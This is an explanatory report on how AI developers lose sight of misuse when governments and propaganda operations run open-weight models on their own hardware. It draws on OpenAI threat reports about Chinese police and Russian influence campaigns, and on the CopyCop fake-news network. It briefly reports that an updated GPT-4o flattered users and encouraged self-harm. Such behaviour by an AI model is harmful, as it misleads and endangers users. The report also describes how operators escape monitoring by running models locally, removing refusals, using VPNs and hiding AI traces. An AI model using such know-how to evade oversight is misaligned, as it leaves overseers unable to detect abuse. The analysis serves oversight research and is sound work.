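# Loss of developers' view of AI use when power-seeking actors run open-weight models on their own hardware

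## What an AI developer can see, and what it loses when a model is downloaded

A company that runs an AI model on its own machines can learn a good deal about the people who use it. The company holds their account details and payment records, usually stores what they type for some weeks, and uses software to scan that text for signs of abuse. This knowledge is called developer visibility. The company loses it when it publishes the model for download and someone runs a copy on their own hardware.

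The loss matters most when the user is a power-seeking actor, meaning a person, group or government office that tries to gain or keep political power by illegitimate means, such as rigging an election or hunting down critics. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has caught some of these users through its own records, including people running influence operations, which are coordinated and deceptive efforts to shape public opinion or silence critics. If they had used only downloaded models, OpenAI would have had no records to search. The known cases can partly show what would then have exposed them, and how early.

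### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as the numerical parameters that define how the model behaves. The developer produces the weights through training, a long and expensive process of adjusting them using huge quantities of text. Running the finished model on new input is called inference, which doesn't change the weights and costs very little per request. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of further training that changes the weights. People use it to teach a model a minority language or a firm's way of writing reports, but it can also remove a model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests.

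The developer of a closed model keeps the file containing the model's weights to itself. Users send text to the company's servers and get text back, either in an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software make the requests. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file, run it and modify it. Many people call such models open source, but Özcan and colleagues object that the label overstates how much the developer has shared, since the training data and part of the code often stay private. The distinction hardly matters for oversight, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and fine-tune it.

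### One request through a closed service

Suppose a propaganda office wants several hundred online comments attacking an exiled journalist, and an employee opens an account with a developer of closed models to generate them.

A developer's first records come from the customer's account. OpenAI classes user profiles, billing information and usage statistics as "system data", separate from the content of requests. So before anyone reads a request, the company has some kind of name, a source of payment and figures on how heavily the customer uses the service.

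It may also check who the customer is, which banks call a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does this for everyone. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require the check before giving access to certain products or models. An individual shows a physical, unexpired government ID, sometimes takes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. A business supplies its legal name, address and official papers, which OpenAI may compare with registration or tax records. A customer who fails the check keeps any access they already had. Anthropic asks for much the same documents and, according to *Identity verification on Claude*, is introducing the check only "for a few use cases". The propaganda office could therefore get a lot of writing done before anyone asked it for ID, and a front company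 with genuine registration papers might well pass.

Next the employee sends a prompt and the model returns its output, and the developer keeps copies of both. OpenAI uses automated and human review to check for breaches of its rules, and by default it keeps the logs for this review for up to 30 days. The logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic also has a 30-day limit for API customers, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, but it may keep text that its classifiers flag for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. An investigator who took up the case in its fifth year might therefore learn that a classifier had flagged the account but be unable to read the flagged text.

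The chat apps work differently, because users want to find their old conversations. Under the consumer rules in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then removes it from storage within 30 days. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years.

Together these records make an audit trail, which someone can later use to reconstruct who asked the system to do what, and when. A classifier, a program that scores text for signs of prohibited use, checks the text first. It would find little sign of prohibited use in any one of the office's requests, because each asks for a short, rude comment about a public figure, and plenty of ordinary people write those. The campaign becomes visible only when someone looks at several hundred requests together.

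Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want to look across requests because some misuse becomes visible only over many exchanges. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through and, on a larger scale, state-sponsored espionage. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that bad actors may spread their work over several accounts or disguise it as routine research.

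If a classifier flags a conversation, a person may review it. For its most capable models, Anthropic lets a small set of approved reviewers open flagged conversations and records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. OpenAI has written that the most critical risks may still go to human review even under the stronger privacy features it is developing. Its examples are threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and a massive cybersecurity incident, so it is less clear that a smear campaign against an exile would qualify.

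The developer can then close the account. It can also report the customer to the authorities or publish what it found, as OpenAI has done in a series of threat reports since 2024. OpenAI has a legal duty to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but for influence operations, the companies' published rules largely let them decide whether to report. If the customer is itself a police force, a referral may lead nowhere, and publication is probably more useful.

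### Gaps in the closed developer's view

Even the developer of a closed model sees only the traffic to its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people OpenAI investigates usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and that one Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. OpenAI could read that operator's requests to ChatGPT but had no logs of the requests to anyone else's model.

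Some business customers have also negotiated zero data retention, under which OpenAI leaves their prompts and responses out of its abuse logs. These customers need prior approval and become responsible for ensuring that their own users obey OpenAI's policies. That is sensible when the customer is a hospital, but a poor safeguard when it is a ministry that is itself abusing the model. The exemption covers content, so OpenAI presumably still has the customer's name, billing records and usage figures. OpenAI can also end the arrangement for a particular customer to investigate severe risks, after which its staff may read flagged content. But it promises to notify the customer in writing first, so a suspect would be warned before the closer scrutiny began.

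In 2026, Anthropic began requiring data retention for its strongest systems, the Fable and Mythos models, which it classes as "Covered Models". Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets the minimum at 30 days on every platform, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers with privacy obligations found this difficult, and eligible ones can now use the Fable models with zero retention in their internal applications for a limited time, though real-time classifiers still check their traffic.

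OpenAI and Anthropic have both been building a longer-term compromise. Under OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, automated systems search prompts and responses for patterns while the data stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under a key that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, but never the text unless the customer chooses to share it. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which has a phased rollout beginning in autumn 2026, also gives customers the option of holding the monitoring data in their own cloud. These designs solve a problem for banks and hospitals, but they leave the readable evidence with the customer, so an outside investigator might have to rely on a ministry to disclose its own prompts.

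Such limits make sense because logs are dangerous too. A curious or bribed employee could read them, which is why Anthropic records its reviewers' access. A government can also demand them. Anthropic shares identity data beyond its fraud-prevention partners only where it must answer valid legal process, and OpenAI makes a similar exception for legal requirements in one of its encrypted storage options. A government that controls its courts can easily obtain legal process. The journalist in the example may well use a chatbot too, and the office that wants to silence her would want to read her prompts.

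### Three ways to run a model

Publishing a model's weights does not hide every user from view, since many users of open-weight models never download them. They rent the model from an inference host, a company that runs it on its own servers and sells access much as a closed developer does. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

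Once a model is downloaded, whoever hosts it takes over the developer's position to see how it is used. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that identity checks and usage monitoring move to the platforms that distribute a model and the businesses that deploy it. Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, produced the framework together.

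| | Developer's own service | Open-weight model on a rented host | Local deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the customer's account, payment and any verified identity? | The developer | The host | No outside company |
| Who can read prompts and outputs? | The developer, often for 30 days; fewer or none under zero-retention terms | The host, if it keeps logs | Only the user |
| Who knows the timing and volume of use? | The developer | The host | Only the user |
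| Who can spot a pattern across requests? | The developer | The host, if it looks | Only the user |
| Who can ban the user? | The developer | The host, though the user can go to another | Nobody |
| Who can change or withdraw the model? | The developer | The host, for its own copy | Only the user, for their own copy |

Some arrangements don't fit neatly into one column. When a customer reaches Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic requires data retention, but the stored data stays with the cloud company. A customer can also rent bare machines and load the weights on them. The company that owns the machines then knows who pays and how much computing they use, but has no routine reason to read the prompts.

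The middle column is the least certain. A host can choose to run identity checks and classifiers with the same tools as a closed developer, but its threat of a ban is weaker because a banned customer can use an identical model from a competitor the same day, or download it. A power-seeking actor with some technical staff and a reason to hide has a strong incentive to run the model on its own hardware, as in the right-hand column.

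### What disappears with local deployment

Local deployment means running the model on hardware that the user controls, with no data passing through the developer. If the propaganda office works this way, the developer loses all four kinds of record. Without an identity, there is no account to tie to an office or a country. Without content, nobody outside the office can read the instructions, which in a political case are often the best evidence of intent. The developer also loses the timing, which could show that an operation keeps office hours in a particular capital, and the volume, from which an investigator could have told whether this was one angry person or a department.

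The office may still keep its own logs, for instance because a manager wants to know how many comments the staff produced. But the people incriminated by those logs control them and can delete them.

Tse and colleagues list "loss of visibility for developers" first among misuse risks. Once the weights are released, they write, "developers lose the ability to observe or trace the model's ultimate use". The developer cannot detect patterns of abuse, trace misuse to its source, or know when someone has removed the safeguards. Z.AI is known for releasing weights, so it had little reason to exaggerate these problems. The framework is a companion to an earlier one by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. The earlier framework's measures against intermediate risks relied on identity checks, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where customers deploy a model. Tse and colleagues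 observe that all three require the developer to control how users access the model, and that open release gives up this control.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give a similar account in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey by researchers from universities, safety institutes and companies. They describe open-weight models as systems that people can modify arbitrarily, use without oversight and spread irreversibly. They say that knowing the customer, watching for misuse and enforcing a usage policy all depend on an API that the deployer controls.

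When someone downloads a model, the developer loses the power to correct or withdraw that copy, as well as the records of its use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which ended the problem for all users. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. If OpenAI stopped offering it, people could still run and share the copies they already had. Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again.

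If the developer of a closed model learns that it writes smear campaigns on request, the developer can retrain it or add a filter, and every customer gets the change. With open weights, the fix reaches only those who choose to install it, and the propaganda office will not install it. The office can also remove the refusals that came with the model. Users can switch off filters shipped alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Only one skilled team has to do this work, since everyone else can download the result.

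A developer can still forbid political or military uses in a model's licence, but it can do little about violations if it does not know who is responsible. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese users put Meta's open-weight models to military purposes, against the explicit terms of their licence.

A developer has to act against misuse before it releases a model's weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, first to vetted security partners for testing, then through an API, and finally as downloadable weights. While the model was available only through the API, the company could watch for unexpected uses. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and fine-tuning can't simply restore it. Casper and colleagues think this works best for whole scientific fields, such as the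 biology relevant to weapons, and leave open whether it can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. Repression relies on abilities of this second kind. For example, a model that can summarise customer complaints can also summarise dissidents' posts, and no developer is going to remove a model's ability to summarise.

The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from frontier models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. This offers some reassurance about lone criminals, but it increases the concern about power-seeking actors, because governments, security services and their contractors have these resources. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals that developers might still use, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed services, but concede that these do not fully make up for the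 lost view of how a model is used.

### The case for releasing weights

Tse and colleagues begin by sorting the benefits of openness into four groups. First, outsiders can inspect a model and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. Second, researchers can do safety work that requires access to the weights. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made such work possible on a near-frontier system. Third, openness helps adoption and innovation, because people can adapt a model to their own language and run it where data must stay on the premises or the internet connection is poor. Fourth, it spreads power, because fewer people depend on a small number of firms and countries for a technology they increasingly need.

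Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of this in practice. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal.

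The argument about power is especially important when discussing political abuse. If every capable model sat behind the API of a few companies, those companies, and any government able to pressure them, would have a record of what millions of people ask and could cut any of them off. A newsroom that runs a local model avoids this problem, since the developer has no log for a court to demand. Unfortunately, a propaganda office that runs a local model gets the same privacy. As Tse and colleagues point out, an open release has no mechanism to admit some actors and exclude others. They do not think the benefits of open release settle whether a developer should release any particular model, and recommend weighing them against the added risk each time.

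### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

All this matters more because, by late 2026, the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points, against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

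These figures depend on when the lag is measured. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day each day afterwards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an average instead, and in May 2026 it put the average gap since January at four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, about level overall with a closed OpenAI model from the previous December, a gap of six months. Raschka adds that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap is probably longer than any of these figures.

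The gap is also wider in some skills than in others. An actor would want cyber capabilities for breaking into opponents' phones and accounts. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that lag for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months in July with the model before it, and six to ten months in earlier internal tests.

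Someone who needs the best hacking model therefore gives up some capability by running a model on their own hardware. A propaganda office probably wouldn't notice a lag of three months or even a year when sorting posts, translating them and drafting replies. It may not need the biggest models or the machines to run them either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from August 2025, includes the finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

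## Chinese police operations on local models, exposed by one ChatGPT account

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a person associated with Chinese law enforcement used more than one AI model. They used ChatGPT mostly to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against the Communist Party's critics at home and abroad. The drafts mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models that the police were running on their own machines, where no developer could monitor their use. This is probably the clearest public example of local deployment coming to light because someone also used a closed model.

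### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. She became prime minister that month. The plan had six parts. Operators would spread negative comments about Takaichi and, posing as foreign residents, write to Japanese politicians to complain about her stance on immigration. They would stir up complaints about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and direct public anger at American tariffs to distract from relations with China. They would also post positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

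ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing. At the end of October they came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without it. The report covered five of the plan's six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia. It also included details that were not in the plan, such as an appeal to unnamed Japanese influencers and a set of hashtags.

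One of the hashtags was an awkward Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found it in small quantities on X, the art-sharing site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October, next to memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections. Many of the accounts posting it were created in late October too. In November a more idiomatic version of the phrase appeared with the same memes. A YouTube channel used both versions on copies of one video, so the same operators had probably corrected their Japanese. The phrase is rare and appeared when the user said it would, which is good evidence that the user knew about a real operation. Hostile memes alone would prove little, because Takaichi has plenty of genuine critics.

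Hardly anyone saw the operation's content. By November 28, none of the YouTube videos had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and posts on X typically got no reaction at all. OpenAI probably saw only what was left of a larger operation, because the user recorded that the platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

The plan was on OpenAI's servers about two weeks before the campaign began. Public sources gave no advance warning, because the hashtags appeared only once the operators were posting. But there is no public sign that anyone in Japan benefited from the two-week lead. OpenAI's investigators were screenshotting the campaign in late November, and the company published the case on February 25, 2026. The refusal delayed the operators by at most two weeks.

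### What the user claimed about the wider programme

The Takaichi campaign was a small part of what the user described. In one draft they wrote that 300 operators in their province worked on influence operations, and other drafts mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The operators supposedly worked on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat and on more than 300 foreign platforms. Their thousands of accounts had made millions of posts on the Chinese networks and tens of thousands on the foreign ones. The user also referred to more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics.

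According to the drafts, the police used AI systematically for monitoring, profiling, translation, content creation and internal documents. They seem to have relied mainly on open-weight models run on their own hardware. In one monthly report, the user wrote that teams in the province had experimented with three of them: DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model; Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba; and YOLOv8, a much smaller model that detects objects in images.

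"Experimented" is a modest claim, but OpenAI could not confirm it. The claim is plausible because anyone can download all three models, and OpenAI had already caught other users in China trying to monitor social media with open-weight models. Police purchasing records would test the claim better than anything OpenAI holds.

One of the user's own figures suggests that the wider programme reached few people. Their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts (under 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. This figure is more believable than the successes reported alongside it, because officials have reason to exaggerate success when writing to their superiors.

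Reach is a poor measure of harassment, though, because a death threat can do harm even if only its target reads it. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether, and OpenAI thinks these claims "should not be taken lightly", given the physical and psychological pressure that the drafts describe. But it could not prove or disprove many of them, because some would need data that only the social media platforms have and others concern offline events.

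### Why paperwork gave the operation away

OpenAI found no sign that its models had written the posts it traced across the internet. It had the operation's office paperwork, but it could have searched ChatGPT's output for every smear in the campaign and found nothing, because the monitoring, profiling and content creation ran elsewhere.

The unit's status reports were better evidence than its posts would have been. Officials write such reports to tell absent superiors what a unit did, how many people it used and how well it went, and outside investigators want the same information. With only the comments, OpenAI would have had thousands of short insults from which to infer the organisation behind them. The same 2026 report describes a Russian network, Rybar, one of whose members had ChatGPT edit a proposal for an election-interference team.

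The police user pasted police secrets into ChatGPT, an American company's app, despite apparently having an alternative. By the user's own account, the police already used AI, mostly local models, for tasks that included work on internal documents.

### What would remain if the user had edited the reports locally

Without the ChatGPT account, nobody outside would have seen the plan against Takaichi before it began. Outsiders also would not have known the staffing figures, the list of tactics or the names of the models. They would have lacked the best evidence that one programme connected a campaign against a foreign politician, the harassment of exiles and police work inside China.

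Investigators could still have found parts of that connection by scrolling back through the public posts of accounts that used the Takaichi hashtag. One X account posted five tweets with the hashtag on November 19. Its only earlier activity was a handful of replies in January 2025 to a tweet by Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, who had quoted the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. The replies insulted both Li and the group.

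In August 2023 Meta had already attributed Spamouflage, a large Chinese influence operation, to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. The US Department of Justice had accused Chinese officers that year of using fake accounts and hacked livestreams to harass dissidents in the United States. The user described a website that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents, and OpenAI recognised it as a Spamouflage site it had exposed in May 2024.

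The victims and the press knew about several of the attacks long before OpenAI did. In August 2023, fake obituaries for the dissident Jie Lijian and photographs of a gravestone for him spread online, though he was alive. Voice of America's Chinese service reported the hoax that October. More than two years later, OpenAI added the user's claim that "cyber special operations" staff had created the hoax.

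The case of another dissident, Hui Bo, shows how much the platforms could find out for themselves. According to the user, operators provoked Hui into arguments on X, filed thousands of complaints about his replies, and created dozens of lookalike accounts to bury the real one in search results. OpenAI could see that X had restricted Hui's account and that the lookalikes existed, but only X could check who had complained. On Bluesky, a smaller network, OpenAI found five fake Hui Bo accounts and used a free online tool to establish that all were created on December 5, 2024.

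People outside the operation would see some of the offline tactics. The user described operators who posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. The dissident could report the visit or call. The user also quoted an official discussing a forged US county court document, which operators gave to a social media platform to try to get content removed. The platform could ask the court whether the document was real.

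This evidence shows what the police did to people, but almost nothing about their use of AI. The closest thing to a public trace of that use was Pixiv's listing of four of one account's five Takaichi cartoons as AI-generated. The label doesn't show which model made them or where it ran. If the user had used only local models, investigators might well have identified another Chinese harassment campaign, but they would have had little reason to say that the police were running it with DeepSeek or Qwen.

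The substitute signals also arrive late. Hui can notice a lookalike account only after someone has created it.

### The surveillance tools of 2025

OpenAI had come across local models in this way before. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts that were active during mainland Chinese business hours and used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool would collect posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, look for calls to protest over human rights in China, and report them to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had already gone to Chinese embassies, and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, said the company had not uncovered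 a tool of this kind before (Metz, *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool*, 2025).

One account in the group asked ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The model named most often in the code was llama3.1:8b, a small open-weight model from Meta. The code called it through Ollama, a program that runs such models on a user's own computer. Meta could not see this use. OpenAI found out only because the account asked for debugging help, and it saw no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models.

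OpenAI could not tell "whether, how, or where" anyone had deployed the code. It suggested that assessing the tool's impact would require information from the operators of any open-source models involved. That information could be available if the model ran on a rented host. If it ran locally, the operator would be the surveillance firm or its police client, and neither is likely to help.

OpenAI published more cases in October 2025. One user wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government entity, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority in western China. The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities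 when people they classed as high-risk and Uyghur-related were travelling.

Neither user asked ChatGPT to do any monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that a government had used either tool. In the Uyghur case, OpenAI did not know what technology the author had in mind. A proposal like this may reach the developer months before a system exists, giving it much more warning than a status report would. But many proposals are never carried out, and OpenAI cannot follow one after its author logs off.

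The October report also describes a group of hackers whose targets matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. They used ChatGPT to write phishing emails, which trick people into handing over access to their accounts, and to research how DeepSeek might automate the work. OpenAI could not establish whether they did so. In at least one case, someone had reportedly registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that was also used to send phishing messages. People who run a model locally don't have to register an email address with its developer.

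### More paperwork in 2026

OpenAI has continued to find office documents since. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", blamed AI data centres for Americans' electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT edit work reports on how to keep fake accounts running. One report, about Facebook, recommended having backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that the platform would not detect the coordination.

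The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked American trade and technology policy and used vocabulary typical of China's public security system. It also asked ChatGPT to outline a monitoring system that would scrape "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send risk alerts. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

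Unlike the police user, both groups also wrote their public posts with ChatGPT, so OpenAI could match its own output to posts on X. Most of the posts got little or no response. CyberScoop quotes Nimmo on the data-centre campaign: "We didn't see any signs that it succeeded."

In August OpenAI investigated AI-generated social media posts and found a much larger operation around the website of the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the accounts that promoted the institute. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, OpenAI's models had not generated the site's content. Some of its articles were years old, and others had the wrong author's name.

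The closest parallel to the police case appeared in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* in October. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that they used ChatGPT chiefly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) mentions exceptions, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

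This operation had far more effect than the Chinese ones. OpenAI rated it Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far an influence operation spreads, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted. The operators said they had used a fake email address in May 2026 to impersonate an education authority in Lima and tell schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. The Peruvian and Polish press covered the story.

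Fact-checks and official denials had already shown the public that some of the stories were false, without OpenAI's involvement, but it was harder to learn who was responsible. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators' updates to their bosses revealed more about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If the operators had written those updates with a local model, the link to Russia might have stayed hidden.

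### How far OpenAI's reports can be trusted

All these cases come from one company, OpenAI, either directly or through journalists who read its threat reports. By October 2026 those reports had exposed 30 covert influence operations. They are an unusually rich source, but a poor basis for estimating how common local models are among such operations. Every local deployment OpenAI has described belongs to someone who also used ChatGPT, and an office that uses only local models cannot appear in the reports, however large it is.

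OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. It called its October 2025 cases from China a selection of its disruptions and a "limited snapshot", and thought they reflected individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it.

OpenAI also has interests in the matter. It sells closed models, competes with the Chinese companies whose models it names, and presents its threat reports as part of a defence of "democratic AI". The June 2026 report is about attacks on OpenAI itself and on the data centres it needs. These interests don't make the evidence false. Outsiders can look up the hashtags, websites and fake accounts, and several match what Meta, the Justice Department and reporters had found earlier. But outsiders can't check the prompts, which are the only source for the 300 operators and the three local models.

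The users are also unreliable sources. The Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims of impact at face value. A Chinese police official reporting to a superior may be just as tempted to exaggerate the number of platforms or mention a fashionable AI model.

### Whether the slips will continue

Such slips may continue as long as closed models are better, because a somewhat better model may be worth some risk when the writing has to be convincing. The June 2026 groups wanted English that would pass as American. The Iranian operators in the October report wanted articles that would get past editors, and they placed almost 100 under false names.

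However, ChatGPT's quality is a weak explanation for why the operators used it for paperwork. DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5 could easily have tidied up a Chinese status report in 2025. Russian operators were still using ChatGPT to write to their superiors in 2026, although much better open-weight models had come out by then. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so they used VPNs (services that disguise a user's location). OpenAI finds it "ironic" that Chinese operators used American AI to attack American AI, and says it cannot determine why they did.

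Habit and convenience seem more likely. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT to write performance reviews about their covert work. They seem to have been employees using a favourite app for routine paperwork, which fits OpenAI's impression that individuals, rather than institutions, were using its models. If so, the slips won't stop merely because open-weight models catch up on a benchmark.

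They could stop because managers forbid them. An agency can ban foreign chatbots and give its staff an office assistant that runs on its own servers. Staff are more likely to obey if the assistant is good, so better local models make the ban easier to enforce. Agencies can also learn from OpenAI's reports how others were caught, and some operators respond to publicity. After online discussion of em-dashes as a sign of AI writing, scammers began asking ChatGPT to leave them out. The French agency VIGINUM found that a Russian operation's use of AI-generated images fell drastically after Meta and OpenAI had written about it.

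Most likely, careless contractors will keep exposing themselves for some years, while the security services with the most to hide will stop sooner. OpenAI's reports would be slow to show the change, because the company could keep catching several contractors a year and could not count the police departments that had stopped using ChatGPT.

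## CopyCop, a Russian election-influence network with its own servers

CopyCop is a Russian network of fake news websites that tries to weaken support for Ukraine and sway elections in countries that back Ukraine. Outside researchers read its articles, traced its web servers and listened to the man who very likely runs the network. From this evidence, they found that CopyCop runs its own AI models, without needing help from an AI developer to find out.

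He is John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow. In 2024 he said he owned several of the sites but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation, according to Recorded Future (2024), the threat-intelligence company that named the network.

### Growth from 2024 to 2025

Many investigators write about Storm-1516 rather than CopyCop. Storm-1516 is Microsoft's original name for an operation that stages videos, often with actors posing as whistleblowers, and gets influencers to spread them. Two Clemson University researchers first noticed it in late 2023. Recorded Future treats the two names as synonyms, but YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) describes CopyCop as a separate network that provides websites for many of Storm-1516's fakes. The second description probably fits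 better, since some Storm-1516 videos go straight to social media.

CopyCop grew quickly before the 2024 US presidential election. Its operators registered 120 new websites between May 10 and May 12, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). The network had invented more than 1,000 journalists for its sites, and some headlines still contained text from the language model. In early June, hardly anyone on social media was sharing the AI-generated articles.

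That December, the US Treasury found that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had paid a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news sites, YAC News reports. The Washington Post has also accused a suspected GRU officer of financing and coordinating Storm-1516 from the start. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference, corroborated his links to the operation but could not confirm that he was directly involved.

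In 2025 the operators set up more than 300 sites, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). 94 of them targeted Germany's federal election in February. At least 141 posed as French news outlets and 35 as American ones. A site for Canada imitated a grassroots movement for Alberta's independence, and a fictional fact-checking organisation called Truefact published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, all new languages for the network. CopyCop also targeted Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the country's September 2025 parliamentary election, and began attacking Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, more than a year before his own election.

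CGE or Dougan probably prepares the most damaging material, the forged documents and fake interviews. The language model seems to do the routine work, which a mediocre model could handle. It rewrites real news stories, often with a pro-Russian slant, so that the site around the forgery looks like a working newspaper.

### How good is the evidence for local models?

Recorded Future thinks it very likely that CopyCop's operators generate their articles on their own machines. It has several kinds of evidence for this, and they vary widely in quality.

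Some articles contain text meant for the model's user. In June 2025 the site Silver City News ran an "exclusive" about a huge Russian attack that was supposedly coming, which ended with a note that its tone was "objective and factual". An article on another site in February began with an acknowledgment of a request to rewrite a text and format the answer as JSON, a layout that software can read. These leftovers are excellent evidence that a program was sending articles to a language model and publishing the replies unread. They only weakly suggest that the model ran locally, because a careless operator using ChatGPT can leave in similar text. Recorded Future argues that "uncensored" models, which have been altered to rarely refuse, are worse at following instructions and so make these slips more likely. That may be true, but small models make plenty of mistakes even without such changes.

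The February article also included the model's own report of its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, as January 2023. This is weak evidence too, because models often report their own cutoff incorrectly, and even a correct date would only narrow down which model was used, not who was running it.

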